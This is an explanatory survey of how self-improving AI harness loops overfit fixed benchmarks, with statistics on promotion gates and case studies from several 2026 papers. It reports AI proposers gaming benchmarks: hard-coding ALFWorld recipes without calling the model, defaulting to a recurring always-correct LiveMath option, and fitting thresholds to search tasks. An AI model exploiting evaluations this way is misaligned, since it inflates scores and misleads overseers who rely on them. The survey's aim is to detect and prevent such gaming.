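# Overfitting to fixed benchmarks in self-improving AI systems, and how randomised hidden tests and promotion rules guard against it

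## How a loop can raise its benchmark score without getting better

A self-improving AI system is a program that proposes changes to itself, tests each changed version, and keeps the versions that score higher. Many current systems leave the language model fixed and change only its harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. The test is usually a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule. The system overfits when its score on those tasks rises but its performance on new tasks of the same kind improves much less or not at all.

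Self-improving systems are especially prone to overfitting because they can run hundreds of comparisons against the same tasks, often without a person looking at the individual changes. According to *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), an optimiser with a large enough search budget and a fixed, finite test can find versions of a system that score higher on the test but perform no better, or worse, on other tasks.

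### The loop

For example, a coding agent might try to improve itself by editing its system prompt, a text file of standing instructions that the model receives before every task. The version in use is called the incumbent. In each round, the same model, acting as the proposer, reads the records of failed tasks and writes a changed prompt, called the candidate. It might add an instruction to run the project's tests before reporting a bug as fixed. The candidate and incumbent then attempt the same benchmark tasks, and a scoring program counts the passes. A rule called the promotion gate compares the two results and either promotes the candidate to incumbent or rejects it. The next round starts from the current incumbent, with one more set of results for the proposer to read.

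Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, built a loop of this kind and ran it with three language models on three benchmarks. Their system runs the agent on one part of a benchmark, groups the failures by cause, and asks the same model for several small edits, each aimed at one recurring failure. A gate then tests every edit on a search set of tasks, whose records the model can learn from when proposing edits, and on a held-out set, whose records it never reads. An edit is accepted if the pass rate falls on neither set and rises on at least one. For MiniMax M2.5, the accepted edits encouraged the agent to create required output files earlier and to stop unproductive runs of tool calls.

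The simplest gate is greedy promotion, which keeps any candidate with a higher score. *who evaluates the evaluator* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that edits its own code, runs a test suite, and keeps the version that passes more tests. The loop in *Veritas* (2026), a system that generates checking programs for agent tasks, ran for 32 rounds. It accepted an edit if the average result over four benchmarks improved, no benchmark got worse, and a set of regression checks passed. It did not test whether a gain was statistically significant or do a second run to confirm it. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that stores every version and at the end selects the one with the highest score on the search set.

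When scoring is repeatable, every promotion under a greedy rule raises the incumbent's score on the fixed tasks and every rejection leaves it unchanged, so the score can never fall. The results are easy to misread because the rule alone produces a steadily rising curve, whether or not the changes make the system better.

### What the score estimates

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, write Q for the distribution of tasks on which they want to measure performance, and W for one task from it. A system A earns a score s(A, W) between 0 and 1 on that task, for instance 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Its population performance is its expected score over the whole distribution:

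V(A) = E[s(A, W)], where W comes from Q.

Nobody can observe V(A) directly. The loop has only a finite set of tasks S = (W₁, …, Wₙ), and the benchmark score is the average of s(A, Wᵢ) over them. If S played no part in making or choosing A, the score is an unbiased estimate of V(A). This means it is correct on average, though it can be off in any one instance. That error tends to shrink as n grows.

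To compare a candidate B with the incumbent A, the gate can take the paired difference on each task,

Zᵢ = s(B, Wᵢ) − s(A, Wᵢ),

which on a pass/fail benchmark is +1 where only the candidate passes, −1 where only the incumbent passes, and 0 where they agree. The mean of these differences estimates V(B) − V(A). Pairing matters because the same gain can rest on very different evidence. Suppose the candidate passes 54 of 100 tasks and the incumbent 50. If their results differ on 40 tasks, 22 in favour of the candidate and 18 against, the gain of 4 points has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 6 points, and noise could easily explain it. If their results differ on only six tasks, five for and one against, the same gain has a standard error of about 2.4 points.

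A promotion is false when V(B) is no higher than V(A). The optimism gap for a whole run is the improvement on the reused test S from the first version to the last, minus the improvement in V. Suppose a run raises the score on S from 50% to 62%, while the score on a large set of tasks that the loop never touched rises from 50% to 55%. The optimism gap is 12 − 5 = 7 points. The system did improve, but by less than half as much as its score on S. A run with a small gap can still contain many false promotions, each with too small an effect to show in the total.

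### Three sources of false promotion

Sun and colleagues trace false promotions to three sources. The first is selection within a round, when the gate picks the best of several candidates. The second is repeated testing over many rounds. The third is adaptive dependence, when earlier results on a test shape later candidates that are scored on the same test.

Selection within a round favours lucky candidates. If twenty candidates each have a true pass rate of 50% and are scored independently on 100 cases each, the standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points. The largest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the expected score of the best candidate is 50 + 1.87 × 5, or about 59%. In about 44% of such rounds, at least one candidate reaches 60%. The candidates are all equally good, so the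 winner's expected score on 100 new cases is 50%. The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, and the best of a hundred would score about 62.5% on average. Testing each candidate on more cases reduces the inflation. With 400 cases each, the standard error halves and the best of twenty would average just under 55%.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated this effect with candidates of identical quality and a shared test of 500 items. The best of three candidates overstated its true performance by 1.5 points, the best of twenty by 3.7 and the best of fifty by 4.0. The overstatement grows roughly as σ√(2 ln H)/√n, where H is the number of candidates, n the number of test items and σ the standard deviation of the score on one item, although this formula gives somewhat larger values than the simulation. This makes comparisons unfair when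 two groups search with unequal effort. When one system reported its best of fifty candidates and an equally good system reported its best of three, the first came out ahead in 94% of trials. Proposing fewer candidates would reduce the overstatement, but it would also make the loop less likely to find good changes. In the experiments of *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), a larger pool produced stronger candidates but widened the gap between the best candidate available and the one that the acceptance rule picked.

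Repeated testing produces errors even when each round has a single candidate. If a test wrongly approves a worthless change 5% of the time, the probability of at least one wrong approval in twenty independent tests of worthless changes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. After a hundred tests it exceeds 99%. Greedy promotion doesn't limit the error rate to 5%, because a change that makes no real difference has close to an even chance of scoring higher whenever the two scores differ. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) likens the greedy loop to p-hacking, the practice of testing many hypotheses on one dataset and keeping whatever reaches significance, and reports that 30 to 42% of all promotions in one set of runs were false. A larger test set only delays the problem, because noise shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of test items, while the number of comparisons grows for as long as the loop runs.

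Selection and repeated testing would cause errors even if every round used new cases. Statisticians have standard corrections for both, which require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Adaptive dependence comes from reusing cases. Suppose a benchmark consists of 100 yes-or-no questions with answers set by coin toss, so that every system has an expected score of 50% on new questions of this kind. The agent's prompt lists the 100 questions with an answer to each. In every round, the proposer flips the answer to a different question, and the gate promotes the edit if the score rises and rejects it if the score falls. After 100 rounds, the score has risen from about 50% to 100%, but V has not changed. The rise didn't depend on luck in the scoring, because each of the gate's decisions revealed one correct answer and the proposer needed no other information.

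Few real proposers are this crude, but they get information through the same channel, and they often also receive scores and full records of failures. Sun and colleagues point out that the usual statistical tests assume candidates are chosen independently of the evaluation set. Once the candidates depend on that set, correcting only for the number of tests no longer protects the gate.

It is less certain how much harm this does in practice. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) observe that researchers have reused machine-learning benchmarks for years with surprisingly little overfitting. To study whether successful strategies are highly compressible, they test whether a fresh agent can reproduce a strategy's performance from an extremely short prompt. The coin-toss benchmark shows why length could matter. Its list of memorised answers carries 100 bits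 about the test set. A short description of a general method has little room for such details, while a harness that grows by one patch per round has much more.

### Two failures that need different remedies

The three sources concern the difference between the sample S and the distribution Q. A harness that overfits in this sense relies on chance features of particular cases, such as a file name that identifies one task or a threshold that happens to suit the tasks in the sample. Testing the harness on new cases from the same benchmark reveals the overfitting. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Harnesses evolved on 45 tasks gave no average gain across three models on 34 tasks that the loop had not used.

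New cases do not help if the same pattern is present across the whole benchmark. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, distinguish task-specific shortcuts from benchmark-wide ones. A system takes a task-specific shortcut if, for example, it recognises one question and opens a known document. An example of a benchmark-wide shortcut is always searching one document store first because the benchmark's builders happened to put the evidence there more often. This second kind works equally well on held-out tasks, since their evidence is distributed in the same way.

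A multiple-choice test with four options shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an agent knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses randomly on the rest. It scores 40 + 60 × 0.25 = 55%. Now suppose the third option is correct on half of the questions, including half of those the agent does not know. Instructing the agent to choose the third option when unsure raises its score to 40 + 60 × 0.5 = 70%. The agent gains 15 points on the search set and about 15 points on any held-out set from the same source, but the gain disappears if the options are shuffled.

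The optimism gap cannot register this failure if Q is the benchmark's own distribution, because V really has gone up. Let V* stand for expected performance on the tasks that the system's users care about. The overstatement then splits into two parts:

gain on S − gain in V* = (gain on S − gain in V) + (gain in V − gain in V*).

The first bracket is the optimism gap, which more or newer cases from the same source can reduce. The second is the gain from the shared shortcut. To reduce it, the evaluator has to change how the benchmark builds or presents its tasks, or find the shortcut in the harness and disable it. Both remedies require the evaluator to judge what the task is. Zhu and colleagues accept that a harness should adapt to its documents and tools, and they consider an instruction to keep an explicit unit for every number legitimate where the calculations need units. Ding and colleagues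 use "overfitting" both for hard-coded answers to particular items and for rules that exploit how a benchmark was built, so their figures combine failures that need different fixes. They separate both from the gain a harness may get by making the model attempt each task several times and taking a vote. That improvement can carry over to new tasks, but running the old harness several times may achieve the same.

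### Hidden tests, randomised tests and distributional promotion

A hidden test keeps its cases, and sometimes its scores, from the proposer, so the proposer cannot memorise answers or tune a rule to a particular case. If the operators use the test only once, on one final version, the score is also free of selection, repeated testing and adaptive dependence, although the loop may have made false promotions earlier. The protection weakens when the gate uses the test in every round. In the *Self-Harness* loop, the proposer never reads the held-out records, but every acceptance decision uses the held-out pass rates, so information about those tasks can reach later versions through these decisions. Ding and colleagues gave one of their loops total validation scores but hid the individual results, and concluded that such signals are not enough to prevent overfitting. A hidden test from the same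 benchmark also does not remove shortcuts that work on both the hidden and visible cases.

A randomised test draws its cases anew each time, from a generator or a large pool. The candidates must be final before the draw, so that the new cases cannot have shaped them. A proof in *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) relies on this order, which removes adaptive dependence if the cases are truly new. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) describes OpsHarness, a fault-diagnosis system that draws a new regression sample before every step so that proposals cannot fit a static held-out set. A finite pool gives weaker protection. If each round draws 100 cases from a pool of 1,000 and then returns them, about 65% of the pool has appeared after ten rounds. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) uses this type of scheme and corrects for the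 overlap. Fresh cases do not solve the problems of selection and repeated testing, since one of twenty equally good candidates will still come out ahead by luck on any sample. They also fail to expose a shared shortcut unless the draw varies the feature on which the shortcut depends. Fresh cases also cost money, and ZayxShawn notes that an agent rarely has a steady supply of new labelled data.

Distributional promotion, a descriptive label used here rather than an established term, means promoting a change based on its estimated performance over a distribution of tests, allowing for uncertainty in the estimate, rather than on its score on a fixed list. Iacob and colleagues apply this principle when their system replaces one of its own evaluators. They rank the contenders by a lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate that true accuracy probably exceeds, instead of by raw accuracy. Such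 a rule can remove most errors from selection and repeated testing, provided it accounts for the number of comparisons. In the example of the twenty candidates, a single candidate with a true rate of 50% has only about a 5% chance of scoring above 58%. But the best of the twenty typically scores 59%, so a 58% threshold would still promote it. Spreading the same 5% risk over all twenty candidates raises the threshold to about 64%, and the typical winner fails. If the test cases stay the same, adaptive dependence remains unless the rule also allows for what earlier decisions revealed, as the REUSE method of Sun and colleagues does. Shared shortcuts remain either way, because estimating V more precisely gives no information about V*.

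A cautious gate can miss real improvements. Suppose a candidate is truly 2 points better than the incumbent and their results differ on a fifth of all cases. A gate that limits false approvals to 5% needs about 3,100 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain, but the Terminal-Bench experiment had 89 tasks in total. Gao and colleagues warn that overly conservative gates reject beneficial updates and so hold back the loop's progress.

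## Agent harnesses tuned on Terminal-Bench and tested on new tasks

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks, such as compiling old software and recovering a damaged database, with unit tests to check the results. Developers of self-improving harnesses have often used these tasks to search for improvements and then reported scores on the same tasks. A higher score may then reflect a better harness, overfitting, or several attempts at each task. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* tries to distinguish these explanations.

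### Evolution against repeated attempts

The experiments used an existing method, Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE). The initial harness had a shell as its only tool and no memory or control code. In each round, the agent attempted every task once. A second agent read the records and reported why each attempt failed or succeeded, and a third then edited the prompt, tools, memory and middleware (code that runs between the model and its tools). The same model filled all three roles, and the researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. They switched off an AHE component that fetches harnesses already tuned for the benchmark, so that any gain would come from the feedback produced in these rounds.

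Every method had a budget of five attempts per task. Parallel sampling ran the unchanged harness five times and kept one answer. Sequential refinement also used the unchanged harness, but started each new attempt from a summary of the previous one. Harness evolution produced one harness for all tasks, while a variant called harness scaling revised the harness separately for each task.

When the agents had no access to the unit tests, the initial harness solved 68.2% of tasks on average across the three models. Parallel sampling, with the model choosing among its own answers, raised the average to 72.3%. Harness evolution lowered it to 67.4%, and GPT-5.4's score dropped from 75.3% to 69.7%. When the tests were available, evolution raised the score from 67.6% to 69.7%, while parallel sampling reached 82.0%.

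That last comparison favours parallel sampling, which used the tests to pick a passing answer out of five, while evolution's 69.7% is for single attempts. If a task counts as solved when any of the five attempts passes, evolution reached 79.0%, parallel sampling 82.0% and sequential refinement 87.1%. Evolution still scores lowest, but it trails parallel sampling by 3 points instead of 12. Most of what the loop achieved on these tasks came from attempting each one five times.

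### The split experiment

To test for transfer, the researchers divided the benchmark into 45 training tasks, 10 validation tasks and 34 test tasks. The loop evolved harnesses on the training tasks with unit-test feedback, and the researchers selected the harness with the best validation score. They then compared it with the initial harness on the test tasks.

| Model | Initial harness: test tasks solved (%) | Evolved harness: test tasks solved (%) | Change (points) |
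|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3 | 64.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 53.0 | −1.4 |
| Average | 63.2 | 63.2 | 0.0 |

Doubling the budget to ten rounds with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 63.0%, a drop of 0.3 points. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* concludes that harness evolution generalises poorly and appears prone to severe overfitting.

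The test is too small to support all of those conclusions. Each score averages two runs over 34 tasks, so one extra success in one run adds about 1.5 points. The changes of +1.2 and −1.4 each match roughly one attempt succeeding or failing.

*Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* (2026), which tested a different loop on an earlier version of the benchmark, helps to estimate the chance error. Its evolved harness gained 6.3 points on 53 Terminal-Bench tasks with three attempts each. This was 1.60 times the standard error, which was therefore about 3.9 points. On 34 tasks, the standard error would be 3.9 × √(53/34), or about 4.9 points, and as much as 6 points with two attempts instead of three. This suggests a standard error of about 5.5 points for each model in the table, although the estimate is rough because that experiment used another model.

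With that error, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about −10 to +12 points. A test that limits false approvals to 5% would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of about 14 points, or nearly five of the 34 tasks, but would detect a true gain of 5 points less than a quarter of the time. Detecting a 5-point gain reliably would take about 250 tasks, nearly three times as many as the whole benchmark contains.

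Averaging the three models reduces the standard error to about 3.2 points if their errors are independent, which gives an interval of about −6 to +6. The experiment is good evidence against a large average gain, but it does not rule out a gain of 3 or 4 points.

The loop may also have produced a better harness that the validation step failed to select. With ten validation tasks, a single task moves the score of one run by 10 points, so the choice between harnesses depended heavily on luck.

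The claim of severe overfitting also requires evidence of a large gain on the search tasks. A harness that AHE evolved on all 89 tasks raised the single-attempt score on those same tasks by only 2.1 points. If that gain vanished on new tasks, the optimism gap would be about 2 points, far too small to detect with 34 tasks. These results fit a loop that barely improved anything at least as well as one that overfitted badly. The paper cites task-specific shortcuts as the cause, but its printed examples of memorised fixes come from harness scaling, which was supposed to fit one task at a time.

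The researchers also offer explanations other than overfitting. The agents already solved most tasks, and the remaining failures may come from the model instead of the harness. A shell and a basic prompt may be enough for nearly everything the model can solve. The researchers therefore tried harness scaling on games, where agents had more room to improve. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the player must discover, harness scaling averaged 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra, compared with 43.3 and 21.1 for sequential refinement under the same limit on actions. These gains show that editing a harness can help an agent learn a game as it plays, but they are not evidence of transfer, because the agent adapted its harness to each game separately.

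### HarnessCompass: 450 held-out tasks

*Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a different result with a much larger held-out test. From SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from twelve Python repositories, the researchers drew 50 tasks at random for the search and kept the other 450 for evaluation. They used GPT-5.4 for every role, with extended reasoning switched off, and again started from a harness that offered only a shell.

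Their system, HarnessCompass, restricts what an edit may contain. Its instructions forbid the proposer to name a particular task, test or private function, or to write code that reacts to words found only in certain tasks. Any advice must come with a condition that the agent can check on an unfamiliar problem. For example, the proposer may not record how to repair one formatting function, but it may write a rule for deciding when to fix shared code and when to keep a repair local. Zhang and colleagues call these written restrictions a generalisation gate, which is separate from the greedy promotion gate.

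In each round, the loop builds one candidate by changing executable parts of the harness and another by changing its instructions. It merges useful edits from the weaker candidate into the stronger one. If the stronger candidate beat the incumbent on the 50 search tasks, the loop promotes the merged version.

The proposer also receives feedback from the agent, which reports where the harness hindered it after a failed task. The system discards reports that the record of the attempt does not support. The table shows the results as the researchers added each part, and its last column estimates the optimism gap from the held-out scores.

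| Version | 50 search tasks (%) | 450 held-out tasks (%) | Estimated optimism gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial harness | 54.0 | 51.6 | – |
| AHE, 20 rounds | 63.0 | 54.7 | 5.9 |
| HarnessCompass loop with the rule on edits | 62.0 | 58.4 | 1.2 |
| The same, plus feedback from the agent | 66.0 | 55.8 | 7.8 |
| Full system, with separate candidates and merging | 66.0 | 60.4 | 3.2 |

On new tasks, the full system kept 8.8 points of its 12-point gain. If the two harnesses get different results on 20 to 30% of tasks, the standard error on 450 tasks is between 2 and 3 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. A test with 34 tasks would have missed a gain of this size about half the time.

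The AHE result is directly relevant to the split experiment, which used the same method and, in one of its three runs, the same model. AHE gained 3.1 points on held-out tasks here, which is well within the range that the Terminal-Bench test did not rule out, so the two results do not conflict. The gain is also only 1 to 1.5 standard errors from zero, and the two experiments differed in benchmark, reasoning setting and number of rounds.

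Adding the agent's feedback raised the search score by 4 points and lowered the held-out score by 2.6, as overfitting would. But the drop is only about one standard error, and the gaps in the last column are even noisier because they depend on just 50 search tasks. The table also can't isolate the edit rule's effect, because it has no row for the same loop without the rule, and AHE, the nearest substitute, differs in other ways.

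The held-out tasks come from the same repositories as the search tasks, and 231 of the 500 tasks come from a single repository, Django. Advice that suits Django's code would therefore help on both sets. Zhang and colleagues also ran the finished harness with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model not used in the search. Its score rose by 8.0 points on the search tasks and 3.4 on the held-out tasks. Some of the improvement therefore carried over to another model, but the test did not show transfer to other kinds of work.

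### A harness evolved on five benchmarks at once

Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, did test other kinds of work. The harness started as a single 49-line file, and the same model solved the tasks and edited the file. Each of the five rounds used 60 tasks, twelve from each of five benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.1, SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to large code repositories), GAIA2 (simulated phone apps), OfficeQA Pro (questions about US Treasury documents) and a simulated bank's customer service. No task appeared in more than one round.

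The loop replaced the old version with a new one, whatever its score, if the new version ran without crashing and stayed within a limit on added lines. The limit fell from 500 lines in the first round to 100 in the fifth. Xu introduced it after the harness accumulated rules in early trials that fitted only individual tasks. The proposer's instructions also included a warning that the harness would face unseen tasks and entirely different benchmarks.

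The held-out set contained 29 Terminal-Bench tasks, each run three times, and between 37 and 100 tasks from each of the other benchmarks. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are averages over three independent evolution runs.

| Model | Terminal-Bench, initial harness (%) | Terminal-Bench, evolved harness (%) | Average change over five benchmarks (points, with 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 50.6 | 63.2 | +5.3 (1.4 to 9.1) |
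| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.7 | 84.7 | +5.0 (1.5 to 8.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46.0 | 56.3 | +1.9 (−2.0 to 6.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.2 | 55.2 | −9.2 (−13.8 to −4.8) |

GPT-5.6 Sol gained 18 points on Terminal-Bench, more than three times the standard error estimated above for a test of this size, and all three of its evolution runs improved on the benchmark. This is good evidence that loops of this kind can produce a Terminal-Bench harness that works on new tasks.

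Xu then tested GPT-5.6 Sol's harness on five benchmarks that were not used to evolve it. The average score rose from 58.5 with the initial harness to 70.9 with the evolved one, but nearly all of the increase came from BrowseComp-Plus, which tests search over a large collection of web pages. The score there rose from 34 to 90. The initial harness passed the full output of every command to the model, and on 65 of the 100 tasks the output exceeded the model's input limit and ended the run. The evolved harness fixed this by cutting long outputs short, and the agent answered 57 of those 65 correctly. On the other four benchmarks the average gain was 1.6 points, with an interval that includes zero.

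The results for GPT-5.6 Luna show how harmful changes can build up without a gate. In the first round, Luna added code that deleted old messages from long conversations. It sometimes deleted the user's request, so the agent kept inspecting its surroundings until time ran out. Luna took the long runs as a sign of useless repetition and cut the retained history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over the next three rounds. Fresh tasks in every round kept Luna from memorising answers, but the loop never compared the old and new versions.

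A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made a similar mistake when Xu continued the process on a sixth benchmark. It added a rule that made one category of GAIA2 tasks impossible, and its GAIA2 score fell from 47 to 38. The loop replayed old tasks as a safeguard, but none of them happened to come from that category.

### Gains on a sealed test

The framework in *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* separates proposing a change from judging it. Claude Opus 4.8 diagnoses failures and edits the harness of a much smaller Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. An ordinary program runs the comparisons and computes the statistics. The system keeps the best harness for each pairing of failure type and the harness part that addresses it, and can combine harnesses that solve different problems.

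The program repeats runs that failed because of the test equipment and checks that a new mechanism ran. On Terminal-Bench, the second check caught a mechanism that never activated. A rule that accepted any rise in the average would have passed four of the ten mechanisms, including this one. A reported gain must also pass a paired significance test, although promotion during the search required only a higher average.

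After the search, the researchers took the harness with the best training results and scored it on a sealed set of tasks that the search had not used. In six of seven domains, including Terminal-Bench, the gain was statistically significant and between 9 and 15.5 points. The sealed gains were 86% to 147% of the training gains, so there was little sign of overfitting.

The seventh domain was SWE-bench, where the harness gained 13.9 points on 101 training tasks and 5.1 on 26 sealed tasks. The gain on the sealed tasks was only 0.78 times its standard error and would have needed to be about 13 points to pass. The researchers called the result preliminary and did not claim that the harness had improved or that it had overfitted. The Terminal-Bench result can be read the same way, since its split had only eight more test tasks.

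On GDPval, a benchmark of professional documents, the researchers used the sealed tasks more than once. They also scored a second harness on them, which gained 11.5 points, against 9.2 for the one they had selected. They kept the original selection, so this did not inflate the reported gain. They also note that no mechanism kept the sealed tasks separate. The weakest of the six results had a p-value of 0.033, which would not be significant after a strict correction for seven domains.

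In *HarnessBank*, a later version of the same paper, Luo, Xue and colleagues (2026) moved the paired test into the search. A candidate must now pass it on a random subset of the training tasks before the full training evaluation. They report gains of 5.1% to 15.4% across all seven benchmarks, and the low end matches the SWE-bench gain that they had declined to credit in the first version.

### Why some of the gains may have transferred

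One likely reason is that the successful loops repaired general faults. The Qwen model often used its whole token budget on reasoning and returned an empty answer. Its evolved harness switched extended reasoning off only after detecting this fault. On a set of coding problems used for training, this raised the score by 14.8 points, while a token budget sixteen times as large raised it by 6.5. Such a repair does not depend on the content of a task, so it can work wherever the fault occurs.

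Differences in the starting harness may also explain much of the contrast on Terminal-Bench. Xu's initial file had no time limit on commands, while the harness in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* already had one, which was lengthened in the recorded edits. On Xu's 29 test tasks, the commercial harnesses Codex and Claude Code also beat the initial file, by 11 to 18 points depending on the model. Terminal-Bench scores can therefore depend strongly on the harness when the initial one is poor enough. Input overflow ended only about 6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's initial runs, so repairing that fault cannot account for the full 18 points.

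The loops also made it harder to fit individual tasks. HarnessCompass banned task-specific content, Xu used new tasks in every round and limited the size of edits, and Luo and colleagues organised the search by type of failure. These measures plausibly helped the harnesses transfer to new tasks, but none of the experiments isolates their effects. Xu acknowledges testing only the whole procedure. The studies also used different models, benchmarks and amounts of feedback.

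Transfer to new tasks also doesn't show whether an evolved harness does better than repeated attempts with the original. GPT-5.6 Sol's evolved harness makes the model review its finished work in a fresh conversation, which it did on 93% of Terminal-Bench tasks. Part of the gain may come from this extra work, and the original harness could use the same computation for a second attempt. The sealed tests offer some evidence against that explanation for the Qwen harnesses. When the original and evolved harnesses each had three attempts per task, the evolved ones still had solve rates 5.6 to 15.4 points higher in the six credited domains.

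## Shortcuts that survive a held-out test: ALFWorld, LiveMath and OfficeQA

A held-out test can show that a harness works on new tasks from a benchmark, but not why. The harness may solve the tasks better, spend more computation on each one, or exploit a pattern that runs through the whole benchmark. Ding and colleagues developed Harness-Delta Attribution to separate these causes. They applied it to harnesses from three systems: Meta-Harness, which rewrites harness code; SkillOpt, which edits only a document of instructions; and AHE, the system from the Terminal-Bench split experiment.

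### Splitting a gain into three parts

The method compares the initial harness H₀ and the evolved harness Ĥ with two further versions. One is the compute-matched baseline, which is the initial harness given as much computation as the evolved one uses. For example, if the evolved harness makes ten times as many model calls per task, the initial harness might attempt each task ten times and take a majority vote. If the evolved harness needs no extra computation, the baseline is H₀.

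The neutralised harness is the evolved harness with its shortcuts switched off. An analysis agent reads the code, prompts and logs and disables each shortcut it finds with the smallest change possible. These shortcuts include fixed answers, lookup tables and thresholds fitted to the benchmark's statistics.

Writing S for the score on the search set, the three parts are:

T = S(H₀, compute-matched) − S(H₀), the gain from extra computation

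O = S(Ĥ) − S(Ĥ, neutralised), the gain from overfitting

G = S(Ĥ, neutralised) − S(H₀, compute-matched), the remainder

O and G add up to the whole gain, S(Ĥ) − S(H₀). Because the agent may miss some shortcuts, Ding and colleagues treat O as a lower bound on overfitting and G as an upper bound on improvement that could generalise.

On SWE-bench, Meta-Harness evolved a harness for a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, that solved 13 more of the 48 search tasks than the initial harness. The evolved harness made 1.44 times as many model calls, and the initial harness solved three of the 13 tasks when given three attempts per task instead of two. Another three depended on a rule that warned the model whenever a patch added at least 12 lines or deleted at least 8. Meta-Harness had taken those thresholds from the search tasks, where successful fixes tended to be short. The other seven came from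 changes such as a message telling the model when an edit command had not modified any file.

Ding and colleagues studied 25 combinations of model, benchmark and system. In four of them, the gain on the search set was not statistically significant, so they did not break it down. In the other 21, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%, leaving 32% explained by neither. Their results vary widely when averaged by benchmark.

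| Benchmark | Settings with a significant gain | Overfitting (%) | Extra computation (%) | Remainder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household games in text) | 6 | 89 | 0 | 11 |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice research mathematics) | 7 | 83 | 7 | 10 |
| CREATE (creative association) | 3 | 0 | 75 | 25 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 5 | 5 | 6 | 90 |

The overall average is high because 13 of the 21 settings come from ALFWorld and LiveMath. If each benchmark counted equally, overfitting would account for 44% of the gain and extra computation for 22%. The 89% figure, which Ding and colleagues also quote in their text, covers only the six ALFWorld settings. Five of these use Meta-Harness and average 98%, while the one that uses SkillOpt has 44%.

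### ALFWorld: a harness that never calls the model

In ALFWorld, an agent gets an instruction such as "heat a mug and put it on a desk" and has 50 steps to find the object in a simulated home and carry out the instruction. Meta-Harness used Claude Opus 4.8 as the proposer and evolved a separate harness for each of five Qwen models. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, went from 0 to 100% success on the 50 search games.

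The harness had grown from 66 lines of code to 503, and none of those lines called the language model it was supposed to help. It compares the instruction with fixed sentence patterns and looks up the likely locations of 47 kinds of object. It then adds a fixed step for each kind of chore, using the microwave for heating, the sink for cleaning and the fridge for cooling.

The held-out test was stricter than an ordinary random split. The search games covered three types of task in kitchens, living rooms and bathrooms. Of the 120 test games, 25 were new games of those types, 20 took place in bedrooms, and 75 belonged to three types of task that the search games did not include. The program still solved 112 of the 120 games (93.3%). Judged by this score alone, the harness transferred extremely well.

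The search games contained no cooling tasks, so the loop could not have learned the rule about fridges from failing them. Ding and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.8 already knew ALFWorld, a well-known public benchmark, and wrote this knowledge into the program. Withholding tasks from the search gives little protection if the proposer learned about them during its training.

The other ALFWorld harnesses also relied on fixed recipes, although those for the larger models still called the model. Ding and colleagues describe the test scores as near-perfect, but they mark one harness as scoring below its baseline on the test games. That harness was for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the largest of the five models.

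### LiveMath: one answer that is always right

Many LiveMath questions include an option saying that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved. This option appears in 21 of the 35 search questions and 53 of the 124 test questions, and it is the right answer every time. An agent that chose this option whenever it appeared and got every other question wrong would score 60% on the search set and 43% on the test set.

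All three systems found the pattern. Meta-Harness wrote code that searches for the option's wording and returns it without calling the model. SkillOpt made the option the default answer in its instructions. AHE told the model to treat it as a serious candidate and choose it whenever a stronger statement exists. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026) includes another evolved instruction file that describes the same option as the canonical correct choice in many prompts.

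The harness for the 0.8-billion-parameter model answered 75 of the 124 test questions correctly, or 60%. It was right on all 53 questions with the recurring option, but on only 22 of the other 71, or 31%. The total score doesn't show this difference, and an evaluator would have to know about the pattern to think of splitting the questions this way.

### What validation prevented

Ding and colleagues also tested whether validation helps in choosing the final harness. In the 16 Meta-Harness settings, where the proposer saw only total validation scores, they took the harness with the best validation score and the one with the best search score, then ran both on the test set.

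Choosing by validation score raised the average test result by 8.5 points on SWE-bench, 8.0 on ALFWorld and 0.8 on LiveMath, and slightly lowered it on CREATE. It improved the result in 10 of the 16 settings and worsened it in the other six. The small effect on LiveMath makes sense because the validation questions contain the same recurring option, so a harness that exploits it also scores well on validation. ALFWorld's validation games included all six types of task, so validation could favour a harness that contained more knowledge of ALFWorld, even if it worked nowhere else.

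In 14 of the 16 settings, the harness chosen by validation still gained less on the test set than the harness with the best search score had gained on the search set. This is a demanding comparison, because selection inflates that score.

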